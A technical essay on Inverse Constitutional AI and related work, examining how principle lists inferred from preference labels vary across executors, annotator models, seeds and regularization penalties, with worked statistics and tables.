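Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence definition of inflation. The first response is one correct sentence. The second has three bullet points with examples, one of which confuses inflation with unemployment. The constitution contains "select the more accurate response", which was right on 70% of the training pairs where it applied, "select the response that uses bullet points" (64%) and "select the response that gives specific examples" (62%). Majority vote picks the second response, two to one. Priority vote picks the first, because the principle about accuracy ranks highest. A tree could pick either, depending on the checks it learned. A judge might pick the first because the user asked for one sentence, a reason that isn't in the constitution. None of the executors is misapplying the constitution, because it doesn't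 specify whether accuracy outweighs two points of style.

### ICAI+ and the gap between executors

Clifford and colleagues also tested ICAI+, a refined way of producing the principles.

1. The discoverer proposes candidates as in ICAI, and the annotator model applies each one to up to 100 training pairs.
2. Once a candidate has enough votes to assess, the algorithm discards it if it applies to too few pairs (under 2% or 4%, depending on the configuration) or matches too few labels (usually under 55%).
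3. If its accuracy lies between about 55% and 65%, the discoverer receives examples of its successes and failures and rewrites it, often by adding an exception. The new version has to pass the same test.
4. The algorithm repeats this until it has 50 principles, from which it selects the 30 for the constitution.

The rewriting helps. Constitutions made only of rewritten principles reproduced more labels than constitutions made only of principles that had passed the filter unchanged.

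The table gives averages over the 18 configurations, on test pairs.

| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, ICAI | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

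With ICAI's principles, the judge and majority vote differ in accuracy by less than four points but give different labels on 26.6% of the pairs. Since there are only two possible labels, exactly one executor is right whenever they disagree. The averages therefore imply that the judge alone is right on 15.2% of all pairs and majority vote alone on 11.4%. With ICAI+, these figures are about 11% and 10%, so the human labels give almost no reason to prefer one executor to the other, although the choice changes more than a fifth of the predictions.

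The rise in agreement from 73.4% to 78.4% is uncertain because each figure has a 95% interval of about four points either way, and the 18 configurations share only three datasets.

### Why a small tree cannot count votes

The decision tree has the lowest accuracy in the table, although a large enough tree can represent any rule about the votes. Clifford and colleagues explain this with a lemma about an odd number $d$ of principles that each vote for one of two responses. A tree that reproduces the majority vote exactly needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves, the end points where it assigns a label.

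A leaf can output "first response" only if the path to it includes at least $(d+1)/2$ votes for that response, because otherwise the unchecked votes could reverse the majority. At most $(d-1)/2$ votes remain unchecked, so the leaf covers at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ combinations of votes. The first response wins in half of all $2^d$ combinations, so the tree needs at least $2^{d-1}/2^{(d-1)/2} = 2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves for the first response alone.

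With 29 principles, that is 16,384 leaves, far more than a few hundred training pairs could fill. Priority vote needs only $2d+1$ leaves, or 59, even when principles may abstain. A small learned tree therefore tends to resemble priority vote. With ICAI+ principles, the trees agreed with priority vote on 95.5% of test labels and with majority vote on 83.7%.

The lemma is about reproducing majority vote exactly. A smaller tree might come close on the combinations that actually occur, but a tree's low accuracy is still poor evidence that the principles are bad.

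### The same principle, different votes

To compare annotator models, Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each discoverer and had all six models vote on them. They measured how often two models agreed that a principle applied. When both said it did, they also measured how often the two favoured the same response. Two models voting at random would favour the same response half the time.

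| Comparison | Agree on whether the principle applies | Agree on which response it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, ICAI principles | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Different models, ICAI+ principles | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| Same model, repeated runs | 87.0% | 80.5% |

(The paper's introduction attaches the 73.0% to ICAI's principles, but its detailed tables give it for ICAI+.)

A model's vote thus differs from its own earlier vote 19.5% of the time and from another model's vote 27.8% of the time, so changing the model adds only about eight percentage points of disagreement. Part of that increase comes from weak models. GPT-5.4-nano's votes matched those of the other models 65% to 67% of the time, whereas the votes of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 matched one another 78% to 80% of the time, about as often as a model's votes match its own earlier ones.

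The instructions probably contribute to the instability. They tell the annotator model to be decisive, to abstain only if a rule cannot apply to either text, and to pick the better fit when uncertain, so many votes may be close to guesses.

ICAI+ hardly changed agreement between models, which makes sense because its rewriting step rewards principles for matching the labels better, not for being interpreted the same way by different models. The exceptions it adds also need interpreting. One principle favours complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy", and two models can easily disagree about when that happens. Another makes an exception "when the prompt requests brevity", but the published instructions for the annotator model have places only for the two texts and the rules, while the judge's also have one for the user's prompt. Unless the texts themselves include the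 prompt, the annotator model lacks the information needed to apply this exception. Some of the disagreement between the judge and the majority vote may come from this difference in inputs.

A vote may also depend on which other principles are in the same request. ICAI asks for votes on several principles at once to reduce cost. Findeis and colleagues expected little interference between principles because each vote is a comparison between two texts rather than a score. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes interference in a related task. When a model checks one response against several criteria, its verdict on one criterion changes depending on which others are listed.

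### How much of the accuracy belongs to the judge?

A judge whose own preferences resemble the raters' can score well whatever the constitution contains. GPT-4o, for example, did slightly better on AlpacaEval's original labels without a constitution than with one. Clifford and colleagues don't report how their judges perform without a constitution, so it is unknown how much of the 64.5% comes from the principles.

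They chose each constitution to make majority vote as accurate as possible on the training pairs, and majority vote's accuracy fell from 69.5% on those pairs to 60.7% on the test pairs. The judge's accuracy fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%. The judge seems to depend less on the particular list of principles, perhaps because it relies on its own preferences or because it gives little weight to the bad principles and makes good use of the rest.

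The test with flipped AlpacaEval labels better separates the effect of a constitution's text from the effect of the model that applies it. GPT-4o wrote the constitutions, and Findeis and colleagues gave the same ones to GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Only GPT-4o did much better with them than without. Anthropic's Claude models, tested with the best of these constitutions, did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo but somewhat worse than GPT-4o. A capable model can evidently follow principles that go against its usual preferences, while a weaker one may not.

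A judge's preferences can also affect its votes on single principles. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o vote according to 21 principles on pairs from HH-RLHF's harmlessness data. In the pairs where every principle that favoured a response favoured the same one, human raters had chosen the other response 28.9% of the time. When asked only which response was better, DeepSeek-V3 went against the principles in 15.6% of these pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3% and GPT-4o in 0.65%. GPT-4o's low rate may mean that it prefers what these principles recommend, or that its votes on individual principles follow its overall preference. The second explanation would be a problem for ICAI, because the votes would then reflect the annotator model more than the principles.

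The 21 principles came from a separate project, so the raters had no such text to misread, and we have only GPT-4o's reading of what the principles recommend. The raters' departures from the principles are therefore not well described as arbitrary, as Buyl and colleagues call them, or as misreading or ignoring the text, which *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests happens in such cases. Where principles conflict or none applies, Buyl and colleagues call the choice discretion, by analogy with judges in court. In ICAI the executor exercises that discretion.

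Schematic adherence measures how closely an LLM judge's overall verdict follows the criteria it receives, using a regression to predict the verdict from the judge's own scores on each criterion. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), the scores explain 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The remaining variation could come from unstated criteria or noise.

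A more direct test is to reverse the meaning of the text. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a language model rewrite criteria for medical answers so that they meant the opposite. A judge that follows the criteria should change its verdict on the same answer every time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, did so in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some of the rewritten criteria may not have been true opposites, although the researchers checked them by hand. GPT-4o's results with flipped labels suggest that larger models would do much better. The test is easy to run and would suit any constitution.

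### Specifications and rubrics

Developers face the same problem when they write principles themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how the company's models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave it to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked whether each of 5,000 responses complied. Pairs of models agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

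In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response provided one. o3 passed it because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because the spec requires factual accuracy and the curriculum left out two well-established theories. Both readings are reasonable if the spec leaves open whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy. Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to force trade-offs between values, so ordinary requests would probably cause less disagreement.

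*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's Claude. Five open-weight models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in over 85%. Requiring all five models to agree is a strict standard, but that rule seems hard to apply to a request for help with a spreadsheet.

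Newer models are more consistent across repeated runs, but they still disagree with one another. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with written criteria, repeated runs of the same judge gave different verdicts at most 8.6% of the time, but agreement between judges was only 0.375 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Random variation within each judge is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

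Some criteria leave little room for interpretation. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, nine model judgments agreed pairwise on 94% of yes-or-no criteria, and two human reviewers agreed on 89.6%.

Even when graders agree on the facts, a rubric may not determine the grade. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), human and model graders of a Thai bar exam all noticed that an answer omitted a particular citation. The regulations didn't cover such an answer, so one examiner graded it strictly, two put it in the upper band, and three models put it in the middle.

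Models can also agree on a reading that the human raters don't share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that model judges came closest to human raters when a rubric described something visible in the text. When the rubric's meaning seemed to depend on the raters' conventions, such as comparing an essay with those of other language learners, all the language-model judges differed from the raters in the same direction. They may have read the criteria too literally, but shared training or a tendency to avoid top marks could also explain the pattern.

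### Can rewriting remove the ambiguity?

He and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to leave the rule unchanged and tell every judge how to interpret it, for instance narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. For the five most disputed rules, these instructions usually reduced disagreement, though for some rules only a few of the 12 strategies worked.

The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. A language model proposes new wordings, and the algorithm favours those that produce the least disagreement among 12 interpreters, each of which is the same model following a different one of the 12 strategies. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. Changing a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty to one that they must "not promote or condone" them lowered the average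 entropy from 0.265 to 0.027.

Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a pancake recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so interpreters can disagree about whether it satisfies the first version and have little room to disagree about the second. Some of the extra agreement on the second version probably arises because it requires less of a response.

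Han and Kim tested whether clearer wording also brings judges closer to people. An editor model rewrote the clauses that the judges had disagreed on most in a rubric for news summaries. Agreement among the judges, measured by alpha, rose from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting the same number of other clauses left it at 0.572. The judges' rank correlation with expert ratings did not detectably change (0.501 before, 0.494 after). On HealthBench and a set of dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

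They explain that an editor who sees only the judges' disagreements cannot know which reading the human raters had in mind. They suggest using the disagreements to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the raters' original instructions to choose between readings. Preference labels can help with that choice only if the readings favour different responses in some pairs, just as only the ten conflict pairs could distinguish D from W.

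## How much do the recovered principles vary between equally good runs?

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) may return different constitutions on different runs, even with the same annotator model and executor. For example, it keeps one rule from each cluster at random, so a new random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) can change the candidate rules. Differences between runs raise the questions of whether different constitutions fit the labels equally well (uniqueness) and whether a method returns the same constitution when the data or the seed changes (stability).

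A result can be stable without being unique. In the invented set of 100 comparisons, adding "select the more honest response" (H) to "select the more detailed response" (D) changes no prediction, yet ICAI would return D alone every time. When the alternative is "select the longer response" (W), D is the only winner, but that result is unstable because changing three labels is enough to replace D.

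### Rashomon sets

Non-uniqueness is usually called the Rashomon effect. The statistician Leo Breiman named it in 2001 after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, which presents four different views of the same murder. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines the Rashomon set as the models in a given class that perform about as well as the best ones.

For constitutions, let $a(c)$ be the reconstruction accuracy of constitution $c$, and let $a^*$ be the highest accuracy that any list of at most $n$ principles reaches. With a margin $\varepsilon$, the Rashomon set is

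$$\mathcal R_\varepsilon=\{c:\ |c|\le n,\ a(c)\ge a^*-\varepsilon\}.$$

In the 100 comparisons with $n=1$, D reaches 70% and W reaches 66%, so the set includes both if the margin is four percentage points but only D if it is three.

Sampling error helps set the margin. If two constitutions predict different labels on a quarter of 400 test pairs, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.25/400}=2.5$ percentage points, so a gap of four points could easily be due to chance.

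*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) uses a broader definition, in which two models belong to the same set if they differ by less than a chosen threshold on every relevant performance measure. For constitutions, one such measure might be how often different annotator models agree on the votes. Ganesh and colleagues also object to fixing the data and the class of models in advance, because developers choose those too. ICAI's users choose the discoverer, the number of clusters and the cut-off for rarely applicable rules, and any of these choices could change the list of principles.

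Similarly accurate models can differ greatly in how much they rely on a given variable. Rudin and colleagues compared seven kinds of model on loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Their accuracies ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%. Scrambling the variable that measures how much of their available credit applicants were using raised a logistic regression's error by 23% but did not change the error of the most accurate model. An analyst who fitted only one of these models could have reported the variable as very important or as irrelevant, depending on the model.

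Noisy labels tend to enlarge Rashomon sets. According to Rudin and colleagues, noise makes complicated models overfit, so analysts turn to simpler classes, in which a larger fraction of models perform nearly as well as the best one. Their evidence comes from tables of numbers rather than text, but the same is probably true of constitutions, because preference labels are noisy and a short list of principles is a simple model.

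### Different principles, same accuracy

Findeis and colleagues say in an appendix to the ICAI paper that a well-performing constitution is rarely unique. They warn that when several constitutions fit a demographic group's labels, someone could choose the one that suits a prejudice. They still consider it useful to know that a harmful principle fits the labels, because a reward model trained on the same data might learn it.

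Clifford and colleagues give an example of two very different constitutions from PRISM that predicted the test labels about equally well. DeepSeek v3.1 discovered one and applied it as judge, predicting 65.7% of the labels correctly. GPT-4o-mini discovered and applied the other, and reached 66.0%. DeepSeek's principles favour the response that "expresses understanding of the user's concern" and the one that "fully embodies the character's traits". GPT-4o-mini's favour the response that "invites further elaboration on topics" and the one that "includes practical cashflow management advice".

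This is good evidence that accuracy doesn't single out one constitution, but it may exaggerate how much the two explanations differ. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair of runs because their accuracies matched. Half of DeepSeek's 30 principles apply to no more than 2.3% of the training pairs, and half of GPT-4o-mini's to no more than 6.7%, so the principle about cash flow may affect hardly any predictions. Much of the accuracy could also come from the judges' own preferences.

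The two constitutions' accuracies are compatible with agreement on anything from 32% to over 99% of the pairs, so it would help to know how often they predict the same label. If they agree on nearly every pair, they are alternative descriptions of the same choices, but if they agree on only 60%, they would label a new dataset quite differently. Ganesh and colleagues use the term "predictive multiplicity" for equally good models that make different predictions, and "explanation multiplicity" for equally good models with different explanations.

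The selection rule can also change the list. Clifford and colleagues compared their greedy method, which adds one principle at a time, with ICAI's ranking by net score.

| How the principles were chosen | Majority vote, training labels | Majority vote, test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ICAI candidates | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Ranking, ICAI candidates | 66.8% | 62.7% |
| Greedy, ICAI+ candidates | 70.8% | 65.8% |
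| Ranking, ICAI+ candidates | 69.4% | 65.9% |

(The greedy figures are up to about a point higher here than in the paper's main results.)

The greedy method's advantage disappears on the test labels, so it probably came from overfitting the training data. The test scores give no reason to prefer either rule. Yet in the published AlpacaEval example with ICAI's candidates, the ranked and greedy lists share only three of their first ten principles. The ranked list is repetitive, with one principle favouring a "more descriptive and elaborate" response and another favouring "more detailed actionable steps". The greedy list is more varied, though it includes a principle about hashtags.

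Different methods also find different features or principles in the same labels. Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from their own method, WIMHF, and the top ten principles from ICAI on each of five datasets. They used regressions to test which ones predicted the labels after controlling for length and the other items on the same list. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 were statistically significant, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50 principles. When they put both lists into one regression, 34 of WIMHF's features and 21 of ICAI's principles remained significant.

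On Chatbot Arena, WIMHF found that raters favoured unsafe answers over refusals and liked Markdown formatting. Neither preference appeared in ICAI's top ten principles. ICAI did better on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its principles remained significant in the joint regression, compared with only four of WIMHF's features. Each list contained information that the other lacked. WIMHF's higher total may come partly from finer measurement, because its features are continuous while an ICAI principle has only three possible votes.

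### What happens when only the seed changes?

Findeis and colleagues ran ICAI on AlpacaEval with six seeds. In three runs, the constitution included a principle favouring verbose or redundant responses. One AlpacaEval constitution had a principle favouring concise responses instead. Each run also used a new set of 65 training pairs, so these differences could come from the data, the algorithm's random choices or both.

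Such reversals are unsurprising, because AlpacaEval's raters have almost no preference on this point. On the full dataset, with GPT-4o-mini voting, a principle favouring the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 80.4% of the pairs and matched the label in 52.2% of those. In a random set of 65 pairs, it would apply to about 52, and in about a third of such sets it would match fewer than half of the labels for the pairs it applied to.

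Three runs out of six also gives only a very rough estimate. If each run independently has the same chance of producing a principle in favour of verbosity, the 95% interval for that chance is 12% to 88%.

Neither Findeis and colleagues nor Clifford and colleagues report how much whole constitutions overlap when only the seed changes or when the labels are resampled. Repeating runs with different seeds would be cheap. Findeis and colleagues estimate a cost of about $2.20 per seed for their main AlpacaEval experiments, so a hundred runs would cost about $220.

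WIMHF finds its features with a sparse autoencoder, and researchers have measured how much the seed affects the features this kind of network learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the internal activity of language models, changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in another, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The figure was 42% for autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

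Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia features appeared in only one autoencoder. Many unshared features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a feature that makes sense to a reader may still be absent from the next run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable features contributed little to the autoencoder's reconstruction of its input, and together they covered much the same range of directions in every run, even though the individual features differed. In the same way, D and W can be replaced with mixtures of themselves without changing any prediction.

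WIMHF's features may be considerably more stable than these, because its autoencoder has only 32 of them and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller autoencoders. When Movva and colleagues split the raters into two halves, the estimates of how much raters disagree about each feature correlated strongly between the halves. But they used the same features for both halves, so the result doesn't show whether a new autoencoder would find those features again.

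### Why correlated principles make results unstable

When two principles usually favour the same response, their separate weights depend on a few labels. In the 100 comparisons, the 90 pairs on which D and W agree determine only the sum of their weights, so only the ten conflict pairs can separate them. If one of the 63 labels that agree with both principles changes, each weight falls by less than 0.03. Changing one of the seven conflict labels that match D has about eight times as much effect on each weight, lowering D's from 0.85 to 0.63 and raising W's from zero to 0.22.

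The standard errors show the same imbalance. When 70% of $m$ labels match, the estimate of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{0.21m}$. The standard error is 0.23 for the sum of the weights, where $m=90$, and 0.69 for their difference, where $m=10$. The labels therefore determine the combined importance of detail and length three times as precisely as they determine which of the two matters more.

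Resampling can measure this instability without new labels. In one version, the bootstrap, an analyst draws 100 pairs at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then reruns the method on the new set and repeats both steps many times. The spread of the results estimates how much they would vary between datasets of this size.

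For D and W we can calculate the answer directly. Each draw has a 7% chance of producing a conflict pair whose label matches D and a 3% chance of producing one whose label matches W. The other pairs don't affect the comparison. Let $X$ be the number of labels by which D leads W in a resample. Then

$$E(X)=100(0.07-0.03)=4,$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=100\,(0.07+0.03-0.04^2)=9.84,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 3.14. W ties with D or beats it when $X\le 0$. Using a normal approximation, with the usual correction of half a unit because $X$ is a whole number,

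$$P(X\le 0)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5-4}{3.14}\right)=\Phi(-1.12)\approx 0.13,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The exact figure is 12.9%, made up of 7.2% in which W wins outright and 5.7% in which the two tie.

More data will help only if it contains more conflicts. If only ten of 1,000 pairs were conflicts, again split seven to three, W would still tie or win in about 13% of resamples. Real sets of candidates contain many principles that overlap as much as D and W do, and any close contest between two of them can change the final list.

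The bootstrap accounts for changes in the data, but each rerun returns only one list, even when others fit equally well. Rudin and colleagues describe the Rashomon Importance Distribution, which handles both problems by finding the whole Rashomon set for each resample and recording how important each variable is across all the models in it. A version for constitutions could record how often each principle appears in the good lists across all resamples.

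### How consistent are raters?

Labels can also change when the same person judges the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use memories, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

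The sample is too small to establish that weak preferences change more often, though it makes sense that they would. The percentages imply 46 comparisons in one group and 29 in the other, so a difference this large in their rates of change could well be due to chance. The overall rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to none.

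A rater's retest rate limits how well any constitution can predict their labels. Suppose the rater picks their usual favourite in a pair with probability $m$ each time, independently. Two choices on the same pair then agree with probability $m^2+(1-m)^2$. If all pairs are alike, 68% agreement means $m=0.8$. If some pairs are easier than others, the average of $m$ is lower, though it can't fall below 0.68. Even a perfect account of this rater's usual preferences would therefore predict only 68% to 80% of the labels. Clifford and colleagues' judges averaged 64.5% with ICAI's principles, which looks better beside that range, although the figure comes from other datasets with many raters.

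Different people sometimes agree with each other more often than these participants agreed with themselves. In *TaP* (2025), human raters compared responses to 300 prompts, with ties allowed, and agreed nearly 80% of the time. The two responses to each prompt came from different language models, so the better one may have been easier to spot than in the study of chatbot memory. Language models acting as raters agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Using models as raters might make the inferred principles more repeatable, but the principles would then describe the models' preferences.

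Inconsistent individual labels can still produce stable averages. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports human preferences about where advertisements should appear in chatbot responses. It repeatedly split the preference labels into random halves and estimated the preferences separately from each half. The reliability of the estimates was 0.975 when the advertisements were marked as advertisements and 0.966 when they were not, where 1 is perfect reliability.

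The net score of a principle is an average of this kind, so with enough labels random inconsistency should have little effect on it. The ranking of two similar principles is more fragile because it depends only on the comparisons where they disagree. Here D and W disagree on ten of the 100 comparisons, and the rater's labels match D on seven and W on three. Suppose the rater relabels them all and, on average, 1.6 labels switch in each direction. This changes 32% of the ten labels, in line with the retest figure, and neither principle gains on average. W would then tie with D or beat it about 14% of the time, which is close to the figure from resampling.

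### Stability selection

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) uses resampling to decide which variables to keep. Applied to principles, the procedure would work as follows.

1. Draw a random half of the labelled pairs, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on that half and record which principles it selects.
3. Repeat this many times and calculate how often the method selects each principle.
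4. Keep the principles whose selection frequency reaches a threshold $\pi$, such as 90%.

In ordinary regression, an analyst who uses the procedure doesn't have to set the strength of the penalty that keeps the list of variables short. *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018) points out that the analyst has to choose the threshold instead.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved a limit on the expected number of false selections, $E(V)$. If there are $p$ candidates, the method selects $q$ of them per run on average, and $\pi$ is above one half, then

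$$E(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With 100 candidates, five selections per run and a threshold of 90%, the bound is an average of 0.31 false principles. With the 30-principle constitutions that Clifford and colleagues used, it rises to 11.25, which is too weak to be much use. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) sensibly advises making $q$ large enough for the method to select every variable that matters. But the bound grows with the square of $q$, so a strong guarantee requires either a short constitution or a great many candidates.

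*Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) identifies the proof's two assumptions as exchangeability and a selection method that does better than random guessing. Exchangeability implies that all irrelevant candidates are equally likely to be selected, which is far from true of principles. If raters care only about detail, W and H are both irrelevant, but ICAI can never select H and will sometimes select W because it resembles D.

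The 100 comparisons also show that stability selection can discard both of two near-duplicate principles. In a random half of the pairs, D leads 83% of the time, W leads 5% and they tie 12%. If ICAI with $n=1$ breaks ties at random, it selects D in 89% of the halves and W in 11%. Stability selection with a 90% threshold would keep neither, although every half supports one or the other. With an 80% threshold, it would keep D.

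Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, proposed a version that runs the selection method on both halves of each random split. Their bounds don't need the two assumptions. They limit the expected number of selected variables that the original method would rarely choose, rather than the number of false selections. This suits principles better, because it is hard to say whether W is false when it matches 66 of the 100 labels. But the bounds guarantee only repeatability, so an annotator model that consistently misreads a principle could still cause the same mistake across splits.

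An analyst can handle near-duplicates by grouping principles whose votes usually match and counting how often the method selects any member of the group. This uses the votes ICAI has already collected, so it needs no further language model calls. Rerunning the discoverer on each half would take more computation, but would also test whether it produces the same ideas each time. In the 100 comparisons, ICAI selects either D or W in virtually every half, so the stable finding is that raters favour longer, more detailed responses.

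## What does a preference for short principle lists decide?

A constitution can express that finding as one principle or two. From the 100 comparisons, Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) returns only "select the more detailed response" (D) when its cap $n$ is 1, and adds "select the longer response" (W) when $n$ is 2. The labels are the same in both cases, so whether the constitution mentions length depends only on the cap.

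A criterion like this, which chooses among explanations that fit about equally well, is a regularizer. The usual recipe is to minimise the misfit plus a penalty:

$$\hat w\in\arg\min_w\ \big[\,\text{misfit}(w)+\lambda\,J(w)\,\big].$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights on the principles' votes in the Bradley–Terry model, the misfit is the negative natural logarithm of the labels' probability, and $J$ measures how complicated the weights are. The number $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much extra misfit we accept in exchange for a simpler explanation. When $\lambda=0$, only the fit matters.

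### Counting principles or shrinking weights

Three penalties are common:

$$J_0(w)=\#\{j:w_j\ne 0\},\qquad J_1(w)=\sum_j|w_j|,\qquad J_2(w)=\sum_j w_j^2.$$

The first, L0, counts the principles in use, which is what people usually mean by a short list. *What is the Largest Sparsity Pattern that Can Be Recovered by 1-Norm* (2019) points out that minimising it exactly is NP-hard, and there are about $3\times10^{25}$ ways to choose 30 principles from 100 candidates. L1, the penalty in the lasso method, is the standard substitute because it is much easier to minimise and still sets many weights to exactly zero. L2, known as ridge regression in statistics and Tikhonov regularization in work on inverse problems, shrinks weights but rarely makes them zero, so the list stays long.

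*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) combines the last two into the penalty $\lambda_1\sum_j|w_j|+\lambda_2\sum_j w_j^2$. The elastic net can drop principles, as the lasso does, but it gives similar weights to principles with similar votes.

With each $\lambda$ set to 1, the 100 comparisons give these weights, where H is "select the more honest response", which never votes:

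| Penalty | D | W | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0 | any value |
| L0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 (lasso) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 (ridge) | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Elastic net | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0 |

All four penalties set H's weight to zero, but the zero comes from the penalty, so it isn't evidence that the raters ignore honesty. Ridge and the elastic net also give length a positive weight that isn't needed to fit the labels. Only ten pairs help determine the difference between the two weights, so the penalty easily pulls them closer together.

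The lasso is closely related to ICAI's filter. When all weights are zero, raising a principle's weight reduces the misfit at a rate equal to half its net score (correct votes minus incorrect ones). This rate is 20 for D and 16 for W. The lasso therefore returns an empty list if $\lambda$ is 20 or more. As $\lambda$ falls below 20, the lasso first adds D, which ICAI also ranks first. But it never adds W, because D already accounts for the labels they share, an overlap that does not affect ICAI's ranking.

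### Two principles with identical votes

If we remove the ten conflict pairs, D and W always agree. If their total weight inferred from the labels is 1, every split of that total fits the labels equally well, so only the penalty can distinguish between the splits.

| Weight on D | Weight on W | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
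| 5 | −4 | 2 | 9 | 41 |

An L2 penalty splits the weight equally between D and W, and so does the elastic net, because it includes an L2 term. The L1 penalty is the same for every split without a negative weight, so the lasso has no unique solution, and a program's answer may depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the columns. An L0 penalty keeps one principle but doesn't favor D over W. Zou and Hastie proved the general versions of the L1 and L2 results.

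None of these answers shows what the raters care about. They may care about length even if the list contains only D, and an equal split doesn't mean they care equally about detail and length. The equal split is still more useful for checking a dataset for bias, because it at least shows that length is a possible explanation.

Ridge regression is also more stable than choosing the best subset of variables. Subset selection gives a short list, but Zou and Hastie call the result extremely variable because each variable is either in or out. In the 100 comparisons, changing three labels was enough to replace D with W, whereas ridge weights would change gradually.

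### When is a short explanation the only one?

In some cases the shortest explanation is unique, and L1 will find it. The cleanest results assume exact measurements. Imagine knowing each pair's lead in score, $Vw$, where $V$ is the table of votes, instead of a noisy label. L1 then recovers every list of up to $k$ principles exactly if, and only if, $V$ has the null-space property of order $k$. According to *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012), this means that for every nonzero change $h$ with $Vh=0$, and every set $S$ of at most $k$ principles,

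$$\sum_{j\in S}|h_j|<\sum_{j\notin S}|h_j|.$$

In words, any change to the weights that leaves the predictions unchanged must fall mostly outside any set of $k$ principles. Two principles with identical votes violate this condition even for $k=1$, because the change $h=(1,-1)$ is split equally between them.

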